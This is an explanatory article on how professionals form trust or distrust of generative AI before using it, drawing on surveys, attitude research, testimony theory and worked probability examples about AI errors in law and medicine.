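# Attitudes toward AI before first use: how professionals form them and what they predict

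## What it means to hold an attitude toward AI before using it

Many professionals form a view of generative AI, the software that produces text, images or computer code on request, before they have worked with it. For example, a hospital might ask its pharmacists in a questionnaire how far they trust information from AI. A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot might tick "not much trust", basing her answer on a newspaper story about a chatbot that invented medical references, a colleague's report that using one saves him an hour a day, and her own firm ideas about what a patient may expect of a pharmacist.

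An attitude before use is an evaluation of an AI tool by someone who has not worked with it. It can draw on testimony, which is what a person learns from others, including colleagues and the press, and on values the person held long before chatbots existed. A non-user is someone who reports never having used the tool in question, so a lawyer who talks to a chatbot at home every evening can still be a non-user of the drafting software her firm has bought.

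### The terms and how surveys ask about them

In everyday talk, people often treat as one thing several attitudes that researchers measure with separate questions. The sample items below come from three sources. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, presents its polls in the *AI Adoption Report* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey. *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce* (McKnight and Choudhury, 2006) reports a study of an online legal advice service. Items without quotation marks are paraphrases.

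| Term | Meaning | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable evaluation | Will AI have a positive or a negative impact on you personally over the next 20 years? | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on a tool in the expectation that it will perform well or that its makers will act properly | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | NORC |
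| Distrust | A positive expectation of error or harm, which is more than the absence of trust | "I feel apprehensive about whether LegalAdvice.com would do its best to help me" | McKnight and Choudhury |
| Perceived usefulness | The belief that a tool would help with one's own work | Does using chatbots help or hurt how productive you are? | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Intention | A plan or expectation to use a tool | How likely are you to use chatbots in the next 12 months? | Gottfried and colleagues |
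| Adoption | Repeated use in real work, as distinct from intending to use a tool or trying it once | "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" | NORC |

Some survey questions only loosely match the terms they are meant to measure. NORC's trust question covers only information, not whether the company behind a chatbot would look after a patient's records. The usefulness question suits people who already use chatbots, since non-users can only guess whether one would help.

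The definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can check. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, describes their model as particularly influential. In the model, trust requires risk, and without risk there is only confidence. A pharmacist asked about "AI" in general might picture checking a dose with a chatbot, where she has something at stake, or planning a holiday, where she has much less.

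Professionals can expect an AI tool to be useful without trusting it. A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot might expect it to draft patient leaflets in a tenth of the time she needs, but still refuse to rely on it for a single dose. Her colleague, who hasn't used one either, might go further and distrust it, expecting it to get doses wrong and leak patient data. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) similarly treated the usefulness of a website and trust in the seller as two separate sources of the intention to buy.

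Distrust is harder to distinguish from a mere lack of trust, and some psychologists have treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. McKnight and Choudhury tested this on 405 American students. If distrust were simply low trust, the correlation between trusting and distrusting beliefs should have been close to −1, but it was −0.68. Distrust also mattered in its own right where students had something to lose. Unwillingness to depend on the site went with a lower intention to use it (−0.63) about as closely as willingness to depend went with a higher one (0.65). Some of the separation may come from the wording, since they built the distrust items by negating the trust items and adding a word of fear or suspicion. Even so, the result is reason enough not to read every "not much trust" as an expectation of harm. The pharmacist may only mean that nobody has yet given her a reason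 to rely on the tool.

### Initial trust and trust learned through use

Much of the vocabulary for trust without experience comes from the early years of online shopping, when many people had yet to buy anything from a website. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002), in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, separated four things:

- disposition to trust, a general tendency to trust others;
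- institution-based trust, the belief that the setting is safe because laws, guarantees or technical safeguards protect people in it;
- trusting beliefs about the particular seller, for instance that it is honest and competent;
- trusting intentions, the willingness to depend on that seller.

In the hospital, these are the pharmacist's general readiness to trust, her faith that hospital rules and data protection law would catch a bad product, her opinion of the chatbot itself, and her willingness to act on its answers. She can have all four without ever typing a question into the chatbot.

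In *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (2004), the same three researchers, McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, measured trust before and after people first used a website. They asked 343 students to imagine that their landlord would not repair the air conditioner and that a friend had seen an advertisement for a legal advice website. Some students learned that one of the country's top 50 law firms ran the site, and some learned that it carried a seal from a privacy scheme or a lawyers' association. The students reported their trust based on this second-hand information alone, then visited the site, looked up the answer to the repair problem and reported their trust again.

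Before the visit, a trusting disposition, a belief that the web is safe and the praise for the law firm each raised trust somewhat. The seals did not raise trust, although most students noticed them. Many did not know what the privacy seal meant, and some thought it was an attempt to look respectable. Together, all the measured factors explained only 13% of the variation in trusting beliefs. After the visit, the perceived quality of the site was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.68 compared with 0.10 for disposition, and the explained share rose to 56%. That increase probably overstates the influence of first-hand experience, because the students rated the site's quality and their trust in the same sitting, and one good impression could have raised both ratings. Trusting beliefs before the visit still partly predicted those after it, with a correlation of 0.62.

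Researchers on automation, who study people working with machines in cockpits, cars and clinics, arrived at a similar division. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 101 papers and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the task, the risk and the person's state at the time, such as confidence in her own skill. Learned trust comes from what she knows about the system. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, applies the model to AI tools for programmers and explains that part of learned trust forms before any contact, from a brand's reputation, experience with similar systems and general technical knowledge. Use then starts a loop in which the programmer relies on the tool, sees how the code turns out, revises her trust, and relies on the tool more or less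 the next time. In what follows, initial trust means everything in place before that loop starts, and learned trust means only what the loop adds.

Hoff and Bashir's layered model is weaker for non-users, who are outside its feedback loop. The model is based only on experiments in which people agreed to interact with an automated system, and people who decline to do so may weigh reputation and risk differently.

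In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images and, before showing any results, asked how accurate they expected it to be. People expected higher accuracy if they were more inclined to trust automation and, independently, if they knew more about AI. Their expectations also carried over between tasks. When someone's final estimate for one task was ten points higher, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher, even though the system's real accuracy differed between tasks. Someone using a tool for a new purpose may therefore start with a judgment they formed while using it for another.

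Trust is only part of what might lead the pharmacist to open a chatbot, and the best-known account of why people take up software, the technology acceptance model, left it out. Davis (1989) introduced the model in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. It is based on two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, the second being the belief that a system will take little effort to work with. As Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) explain in *Technology Acceptance Model*, a system's features shape these beliefs, the beliefs shape attitude or intention, and intention leads to use. Later versions added social influence, such as the opinion of colleagues. Davis studied 152 people and four programs, and found that usefulness correlated at 0.63 with the use people reported in one study and at 0.85 with the use they predicted for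 themselves in another. The higher figure compares two opinions held by the same person, so it doesn't measure what people later did. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) compared intention with later use, and found that intention measured at the start correlated at only 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, against 0.63 for intention measured at the end of that period. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in use, which leaves plenty of people who mean to use a program and don't, or who use one they hadn't planned to.

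These frameworks predate chatbots by decades, but *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) points out that research on trust in AI is still based largely on the work of Davis and of McKnight and colleagues.

### How many people are in this position

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, which found that 51% never use chatbots. The share ranged from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 and over. Pew's definition of a non-user differs slightly from the one above. Respondents said whether they ever use chatbots, so the 51% could include a person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up.

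Most adults who don't use chatbots have still heard something about them. About 49% of adults use chatbots and only 13% had heard nothing about them, so even if everyone in that 13% was a non-user, about three quarters of non-users had heard something. Many non-users have also encountered AI in search results. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of the results, so at least a fifth or so of non-users must read them.

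Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons, and each person could name several. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about their personal information for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%, and fear that others would judge them for 3%. Concern about personal information relates to the makers' conduct and doubt about accuracy relates to performance, so both bear on trust as defined earlier. Lack of interest, which is closer to low perceived usefulness, was a major reason for more people than either. None of the five reasons concerned work, which matters for professionals because a nurse whose hospital blocks chatbots, for example, could not give that as a reason.

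Among the non-users, 67% thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including the 40% who thought it "not at all" likely. Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, and 5% very or extremely likely. Most of the rest were unsure.

These figures describe adults in general, many of them retired. The same Pew survey found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. NORC asked about AI use at work three times in 2025. Between April and November, the share who never used it there fell from 58% to 45%, and the share who used it daily rose from 15% to 23%. NORC describes its sample as adults nationwide (1,090 in November), so people without jobs may inflate the "never" share. NORC also asked about AI of every kind, while Pew asked only about chatbots, which probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys.

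The two surveys offer only education as a proxy for being a professional. In November 2025, 74% of people with a bachelor's degree told NORC that they used AI at work at least occasionally, up from 58% in April. The figure for people with a high school education or less was 38%. Roughly one graduate in four therefore still never used AI at work, and that share is likely to be lower now. Research on single professions does not always establish who the non-users are. *Determinants of Intention to Use Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnosis Support System*, for example, examines initial trust among medical students in Vietnam. The researchers assumed that the students had no experience of AI because the medical curriculum contained no course on it, but students could have used AI on their phones.

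Non-users trust AI less. NORC found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it in their personal lives, and 43% of that second group had no trust at all. NORC's report interprets this as a sign that familiarity builds confidence. A poll at a single date cannot establish that, because the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that people who already trusted AI were the ones who started using it. A panel study, which questions the same people at two or more dates, can show whether trust or use came first. An information experiment, which gives randomly chosen people a fact or message and measures what changes, can show whether testimony changes opinions without any use of AI.

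There are three main views of answers like the pharmacist's. The first is that distrust before use comes from inexperience and would fade with practice. Microsoft researchers' trial of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, offers some evidence on this. The second is that such distrust can be reasonable, because a person may have good grounds to expect errors or harm from a tool she has never used. The third is that working conditions matter more than attitudes, so access, permission and time to learn determine who adopts AI, whatever people felt about it beforehand. Gallup's 2026 workplace study provides some evidence on this view.

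## The view that distrust before use comes from inexperience

According to this view, a pharmacist who ticks "not much trust" without having used a chatbot is mostly guessing from a newspaper story and a colleague's word. A few weeks of practice would give her a better basis for judgment, and her distrust would fade unless the tool really is bad. Some good evidence supports this view. In surveys from several countries, non-users think much worse of AI than users do, and experiments by the psychologist Russell Fazio and his colleagues help explain how a mistaken dislike can last.

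### The gap between users and non-users

In March 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,061 people in the UK for Florian Stoeckel's research team at the University of Exeter. Among people who did not use generative AI, 49% saw it as a threat to their job security and 17% saw it as an opportunity. Among frequent users, 18% saw a threat and 50% saw an opportunity. In the University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace*, the team calls use the "single strongest factor" linked to people's views.

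The team found the same divide elsewhere. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* covers more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, and in all of them the widest divide was between users and non-users. In the UK, 48% of non-users saw a threat, compared with 21% of users, this time including occasional users. In Hungary, the figures were 29% and 16%. The University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports 37% and 13% for Germany. Wages, job markets and welfare systems differ between these countries, so a scare in one country is unlikely to explain the gap.

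Fear for one's job is a poor measure of distrust, though. A translator might feel threatened because she expects the software to translate well. Users and non-users also differed in age. In the first UK survey, 89% of people over 65 were non-users, compared with 37% of those aged 18 to 29, and older people were more likely to see a threat. Some of the gap between users and non-users may therefore be a selection effect.

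Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) came closer to asking about trust in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, which asked 960 Americans what they thought of generative AI's capabilities and impact. Most non-users had a low opinion of both, while users overwhelmingly had a high one. Users were also much more likely to recall a good experience with the technology, as the inexperience view would predict. However, only 6.5% of participants, about 62 people, were non-users. The researchers had advertised the survey online as "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

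The evidence on professionals is thinner. *Routine Generative AI Use and Acceptance of Medical AI* (Mitsuhashi, 2026) surveyed 100 healthcare workers in Japan and asked whether, as patients, they would accept five medical uses of AI. One was a system that suggests treatments to a doctor, who then decides together with the patient. Of the 68 who used generative AI rarely or never, 34% would not accept this system, compared with 6% (two people) of the 32 who used generative AI at least several times a month.

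The heavier users were also more likely to be interested in new technology in general (62.5% compared with 26.5%). After Mitsuhashi adjusted for this and for factors such as age, education and income, the lower-use group was still about four times as likely to reject the treatment system. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 14.3, because so few of the heavier users rejected the system. For AI that helps doctors read scans, the adjusted difference could easily have been due to chance. Inexperience doesn't always lead to distrust, since two thirds of the people who rarely or never used generative AI accepted the treatment system.

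### Attitudes built on direct experience

In the 1970s Fazio, Dennis Regan and Mark Zanna studied why people so often fail to act on the attitudes they report. They argued that it depends partly on how people formed those attitudes. People who have direct experience of something hold their opinions of it more confidently, and act on them more often, than people who have only heard about it.

Regan and Fazio (1977), in *On the consistency between attitudes and behavior*, studied first-year students during a housing shortage at Cornell University. Some students had to live in temporary dormitories, while others had ordinary rooms and knew about the shortage only second-hand. The researchers asked the students for their attitudes toward the shortage and then gave them the chance to take part in activities to relieve it. Attitudes predicted action better among the students who had lived in the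 temporary dormitories. However, those students also had more to gain from ending the shortage, and that alone could have made them readier to act on their opinions.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of this problem. In *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, Fazio and Zanna (1978) confirmed that people who formed an attitude through direct experience held it more confidently and behaved more consistently with it. In a second experiment, they led some people to believe they were confident in their attitudes, and those people then acted more consistently with them. Confidence therefore seems to affect behaviour in its own right, and may be one reason experience matters.

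Direct experience may also make an attitude easier to recall. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory* (Kallgren and Wood, 1986) credits Fazio, Zanna and others with the idea that such experience strengthens the mental link between a thing and one's evaluation of it. A pharmacist who has used a chatbot for a month would know at once what she thinks of it if a colleague suggested using one. A pharmacist who has only read about chatbots might have to form her opinion on the spot, and that opinion could vary with what she happened to remember.

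The same pattern appears in shopping. *Attitude-Behavior Consistency* found that attitudes toward a product predict purchases very well when they are based on trying it, but significantly less well when they are based on advertising.

If the theory holds for AI, a non-user's distrust should change fairly easily once she uses the tool. Until then, it should only weakly predict whether she will start. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, described earlier, found a weak link between early intentions and later use, which is consistent with this. However, the intentions measured later were also closer in time to the use they were meant to predict.

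The theory implies that experience makes people's attitudes firmer, not necessarily more favourable. A pharmacist who catches a chatbot inventing a dose in her first week will probably distrust it more than before, and her distrust will be harder to reverse than that of a colleague who has only read about such errors.

### How avoidance protects a mistaken belief

Second-hand distrust can last even if it is loosely held, because it gives the pharmacist a reason not to use the tool, and only using it would let experience correct her. If her distrust is mistaken, she may never find out, whereas someone who wrongly expects good results will try the tool and discover the error.

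Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this with a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). They asked 88 students to survive on an imaginary planet where the only food was beans. On each turn, a student saw a bean and chose whether to eat it. Some beans added ten units of energy and others took ten away, and every turn used up one unit whether or not the student ate. Students earned five cents for each unit left at the end. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, but no simple rule separated good from bad. Students had to learn which kinds were good, and they saw a bean's effect only if they ate it.

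After three rounds of 36 beans, the students sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have given 50%. They had learned to recognize bad beans better than good ones, and they mistook many good beans for bad.

The difference between good and bad beans seems to have come from the missing information about refused beans, rather than from people paying more attention to losses. In a second experiment with 208 students, half also saw what each bean they refused would have done. The difference disappeared in that group but remained large in the other. The result was the same whether the instructions were about winning points or about not losing them.

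Students in the game were also biased against beans they had never seen, calling them bad more often than good even when the beans looked equally similar to known good and bad ones. Showing students the effects of the beans they refused did not remove this second bias. If professionals judge software the same way, a bad experience with one AI tool could count against the next one, even if the two have little in common.

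Eiser, Fazio and colleagues explored the same idea in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* by training a small neural network to tell good inputs from bad ones. They argue that when attitudes guide what a learner approaches and avoids, mistaken negative beliefs are likely to go uncorrected for longer than mistaken positive ones. Denrell (2005) made a related argument that people who make a bad first impression get fewer chances to correct it because others avoid them.

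The students in the bean game began with no opinion and ate more than 60% of the beans in the first round. Many professionals hear warnings about AI before they try it, so they may sample far less.

Suppose that a tool suits 60 of 100 professionals, and that each of the 100 has a 70% chance of hearing correctly whether it suits them. Those who hear good things try the tool and find out whether it does, while the rest stay away.

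| What they hear | The tool suits them (60 people) | The tool does not suit them (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Good things, so they try it | 42 keep using it | 12 find out and stop |
| Bad things, so they stay away | 18 wrongly avoid it | 28 rightly avoid it |

False reports mislead 30 people. Twelve try an unsuitable tool and discover the mistake, but the other 18 avoid a suitable one and do not. The only mistakes left uncorrected are therefore those of people who wrongly avoid the tool, even though the reports were equally reliable in both directions.

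Slight distrust would be enough to keep those 18 away. Direct-experience theory suggests that people seldom act on second-hand opinions, but staying away requires no action. A busy lawyer with a mild doubt about a drafting tool can keep working as before.

A survey of these 100 people would find that all 42 remaining users liked the tool and all 46 people who had never tried it expected it to be bad. Yet trying the tool confirmed the good opinion of 42 people, worsened the opinion of 12, and improved nobody's. If an employer now required the 46 non-users to try it, 18 of them (39%) would change their minds and the other 28 would find that they had been right. So even if the trap works as described, most of the distrust in this example would remain after first use.

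### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that people hear about the tool only once. Suppose each of the 18 later receives a second, independent report that is also right 70% of the time, and acts on it. About 13 would then try the tool, leaving about 5 still avoiding it. The second bean experiment supports this, because students' bias against good beans disappeared once they could see what they were missing. Watching a colleague use the tool might have a similar effect in an office. But students in the game always saw the truth, whereas a colleague may exaggerate or do different work, and several colleagues may be repeating the same news story.

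The example also depends on one try being enough to show whether the tool suits someone. A person it would suit might begin with the wrong task, get a poor answer and give up. If that happened to 7 of the 42 satisfied users, the number wrongly avoiding the tool would rise from 18 to 25. Those 7 would have used the tool, but too little to judge it.

Mistaken trust is a more serious problem for the inexperience view. A student who chose a bad bean saw their energy drop on the screen at once. But a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, and a doctor who does not check a plausible but false drug interaction may go on trusting the tool for months. Experience could then strengthen a false belief instead of correcting it.

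Whether this would outweigh the avoidance trap depends on how many people the tool suits. Let *s* be the share of people it suits, *q* the chance that a report is right, and *m* the share of unsuited users who never notice the problem. The share of people who wrongly avoid the tool is then *s*(1 − *q*), and the share who wrongly use it is (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)*m*. Both contain the factor (1 − *q*), so the accuracy of the reports does not affect which mistake is more common. Wrong avoidance is more common when *s* is greater than (1 − *s*)*m*.

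If a tool suits 60 people in 100, mistaken distrust is always more common than false trust, because even if all 12 unsuited users failed to notice the poor fit, they would be fewer than the 18 who wrongly stay away. But if the tool suited only 30 people in 100, 9 would wrongly avoid it and 21 unsuited people would try it. False trust would then be the more common mistake if more than 9 of those 21 failed to notice. The more common mistake is also not necessarily the more harmful one. One doctor who relies on a wrong dose may do more damage than several who miss out on a faster way to write letters.

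Li and colleagues' survey suggests, indirectly, that people who use AI learn mainly about the failures they happen to see. The researchers showed people everyday situations involving an imaginary chatbot and asked some of them what could go wrong. Participants, nearly all of them users, most often named false or poor-quality answers, which they could see for themselves. They rarely mentioned improper data collection or malicious use. When they explained their opinion of AI's capabilities, 55% of the answers contained only praise, and one participant called AI "non biased and fact based". The researchers did not check participants' own work, so the survey does not prove that they had missed errors in it.

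Non-users brought up improper data collection more often than users did, and one objected that generative AI relies on the theft of other people's work. Trying a chatbot would not settle that objection or show a pharmacist whether the company keeps her patients' records. The avoidance trap concerns beliefs that use can correct, such as whether a tool saves time on a particular task, but use would not resolve many of non-users' objections to AI.

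Concern can also grow among experienced users. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking in 2021. According to the article, that age group also uses AI the most. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a UK poll in which lack of trust was the main barrier for people who avoid AI, but even weekly users had serious doubts about AI-generated content. Pew's question was about AI's effects on society, so a young accountant could be worried and still rely on a chatbot every day. Even so, these results are hard to explain if unfamiliarity is the main source of negative attitudes.

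Lack of knowledge may even make people more favourable to AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. The paper attributes this to these people more often seeing AI as magical and feeling awe when it does things that seem to require a human mind. Someone who understands how a chatbot produces text is less likely to be amazed by a poem it has written.

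Knowing about AI, however, may affect attitudes differently from having used it. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. But the evidence on knowledge is mixed, since in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues described earlier, people who knew more about AI expected it to be more accurate. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to trust a chatbot therefore can't assume that a lecture on how chatbots work will have the same effect as an afternoon using one, and the lecture might make some of them more wary.

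## The view that distrust without experience can be reasonable

A pharmacist can reasonably distrust a chatbot she has never used if tests and colleagues' reports point to errors in it. She already judges medicines from clinical trials, safety warnings and what other pharmacists have seen, and people don't think less of her judgment because she hasn't taken every medicine herself. Taking a drug would teach her little, because a week without side effects is weak evidence about a reaction that harms one patient in a thousand.

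Her distrust can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. In *Of Miracles*, the philosopher David Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was mistaken, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly", because frost was unlike anything he knew and he needed very strong testimony to believe in it. A reasonable pharmacist can likewise be one of the people in the earlier calculation who avoid a tool that would have suited them.

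### When to believe other people

Hume thought that people should trust witnesses only as far as experience supports it. He argued that we believe what others tell us because we have usually found it to match the facts. He listed reasons for suspicion: the witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. He also warned that people enjoy surprising stories and like to pass them on. This applies to stories of a chatbot inventing court cases as much as to stories of one doing a week's work in an hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the modern version of his view reductionism. Reductionism holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony.

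Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, started from trust instead. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes his 1764 argument that people have two matching natural tendencies, one to tell the truth and the other to believe what they hear. He thought that children believe everything until they encounter lies, and that adults keep much of the habit. In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady treated testimony as a source of knowledge equal to perception, memory and inference. He wrote that when we are asked how we know something, we can answer "Jones told me" as properly as "I saw it". On this approach, a hearer is entitled to believe what someone says unless she has a reason not to.

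Coady objected that nobody could fully meet Hume's standard. Checking one person's word usually means relying on another's, and few people have time to verify much medicine or history. A milder version of reductionism requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, but even that seems too strict for a visitor who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. Default trust, on the other hand, seems too lenient, since it would appear to permit believing an anonymous blogger. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and disagree mainly about how and when people learn from it.

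Suppose a colleague tells the pharmacist that a chatbot gave him a dose ten times too high. She can reasonably believe him under both theories. She has worked with him for years and found him careful, which meets Hume's standard, and she has no reason to doubt him, which is enough for Reid and Coady. The theories would give different answers only if she had read about the error in an anonymous post, because she would then have no evidence that the author was reliable.

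Default trust is less help when another colleague insists that the same chatbot is safe to rely on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and suggested five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including whether one can answer the other's points;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what qualified third parties think of them, including their formal credentials;
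- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Interests are often the easiest of these for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A software company's figures for its own product deserve similar caution, as do warnings from a profession whose fees the product threatens.

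Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, although a novice seems unable to tell whether an expert was right. He answered that a claim only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. People who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happens if they are in the right town. A lawyer who does not know how a chatbot produces text can still look up whether a case it cited exists.

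### How repeated reports produce too much distrust

Goldman warned against simply counting the people who agree with a claim. On his analysis, a second person's agreement is extra evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion, and a rumour does not become more credible because a fourth person repeats it. If a colleague passes on 40% of the true headlines he reads and 40% of the false ones, his passing one on is no evidence that it is true.

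Suppose the pharmacist begins at even odds that a chatbot is reliable enough for her work, and that each negative report is twice as likely if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then works as follows:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the tool is reliable ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

Each independent report therefore halves the odds. A retelling that would have reached her either way multiplies them by 1.

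| What she has heard | Odds that the tool is reliable | Chance that it is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One negative report | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Two independent reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Three independent reports | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Three reports repeating one news story | 1 to 2 | 33% |

If she mistakes three retellings for three separate failures, she will put the chance that the chatbot is reliable at 11%, when her evidence supports 33%. Her distrust is excessive even if the original story is true. Six retellings would take her estimate below 2%. The mistake also weakens the effect of good news. One independent favourable report, twice as likely if the chatbot is reliable as if it is not, should raise her estimate to 50%, but would raise it to only 20%.

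Many reports are partly independent. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general, and that this matters for rumours. A colleague who tries to confirm a story before passing it on adds some evidence. If each of the two retellings were 1.2 times as likely when the chatbot is unreliable as when it is reliable, the pharmacist should end up at 26%.

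Two sources can mislead even careful people when both draw on the same origin. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled on sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases invented by AI, and attached one of the fake cases to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two major legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the full text of the fake case and took a few days to remove it. A lawyer who checked one database against the other during those days would have found the case in both, because both had copied the same court document. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count, but all the reports a person reads about it still concern a single brief.

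Statistics can circulate in the same way. The law library took its count of 1,058 American cases involving improper use of AI from legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database. Two other articles also draw on that database: heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, which repeats a radio report of more than 1,300 cases worldwide, and Langham (2026), which discusses the problem for lawyers in Maryland. A lawyer who reads all three articles has seen evidence of many failures but only one source for their number.

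People can also easily count one failure as two when it makes the news twice. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026, partly for citing four cases that did not exist. In October 2025, a federal court had already fined her $7,500 for the same citations.

Even separate failures may deserve less weight than they get in the worked example. Charlotin explains that his database does not track how widely AI is used in court filings, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. If thousands of lawyers use a tool, a few will probably file its mistakes and make the news even if the tool is fairly reliable. News of one failure is only slightly more likely for a bad tool than for a good one, so it should barely change the odds that the tool is bad. About 60% of the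 American cases also involved people representing themselves, who may be worse at spotting a false citation. On the other hand, the database leaves out every error that nobody caught.

### Systematic tests and personal trials

A systematic test provides the missing error rate because researchers count the right answers as well as the wrong ones. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested leading AI tools for legal research. The tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering, which should reduce made-up answers.

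A lawyer could discover errors that common herself. If she checked a tool's answers to ten questions, she would have about a 16% chance of seeing no error at the lower rate and a 2% chance at the higher one. Rare errors are much harder to find. If a chatbot gets a dose dangerously wrong once in 100 answers, a pharmacist who checks ten answers has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. She would have to check about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of catching one.

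People can also misjudge their own experience. Dubach summarises a randomised trial from 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Someone who had read the results but never used the tools would have had a better idea of their effect on speed than the programmers who had just used them.

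Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about software, takes the argument further in *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*. He compares trying a chatbot to visiting a psychic, because plausible answers can trigger the Barnum effect, in which people find vague statements remarkably accurate. The comparison fits open-ended advice better than court citations, which users can look up.

Systematic results go out of date, however, and within a year the programming trial's finding had become a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, collected the data between February and June 2025 and began a new experiment that August, in which ten of the original programmers took about 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took about 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no gain, but METR thinks they are probably too low because some programmers declined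 to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

Other people's reports and personal trials both become weaker evidence as AI models change. A lawyer who gave up on a free chatbot in 2023 has first-hand evidence, but about a model much weaker than those on sale now. Suppose the reports in the worked example are old, so that each is only 1.25 times as likely if the current tool is unreliable as if it is reliable, instead of twice as likely. Three independent reports would then leave a 34% chance that the tool is reliable, about the same as one recent report would. Distrust that was reasonable in 2023 therefore needs fresh evidence to remain reasonable, though that evidence can come from other people.

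A personal trial has the advantage of using the person's own work. A solicitor cannot learn from a test of legal research tools whether one would improve her letters to clients, and a 17% error rate may matter little if she checks every citation anyway. A trial is usually the better way to find out whether a tool helps with a particular job, although published tests are usually better for estimating how often it fails.

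### Objections that a successful trial does not answer

Some people refuse AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. They may object to its effects on jobs, companies' use of other people's work without consent, its environmental impact, or the power it gives employers. Many people have more than one kind of doubt. In the Pew survey described earlier, Gottfried and colleagues found that 76% of non-users gave doubts about accuracy as at least a minor reason for not using chatbots, and 79% gave concern about their personal information, so at least 55% must have given both. Accurate answers would remove only one of those reasons.

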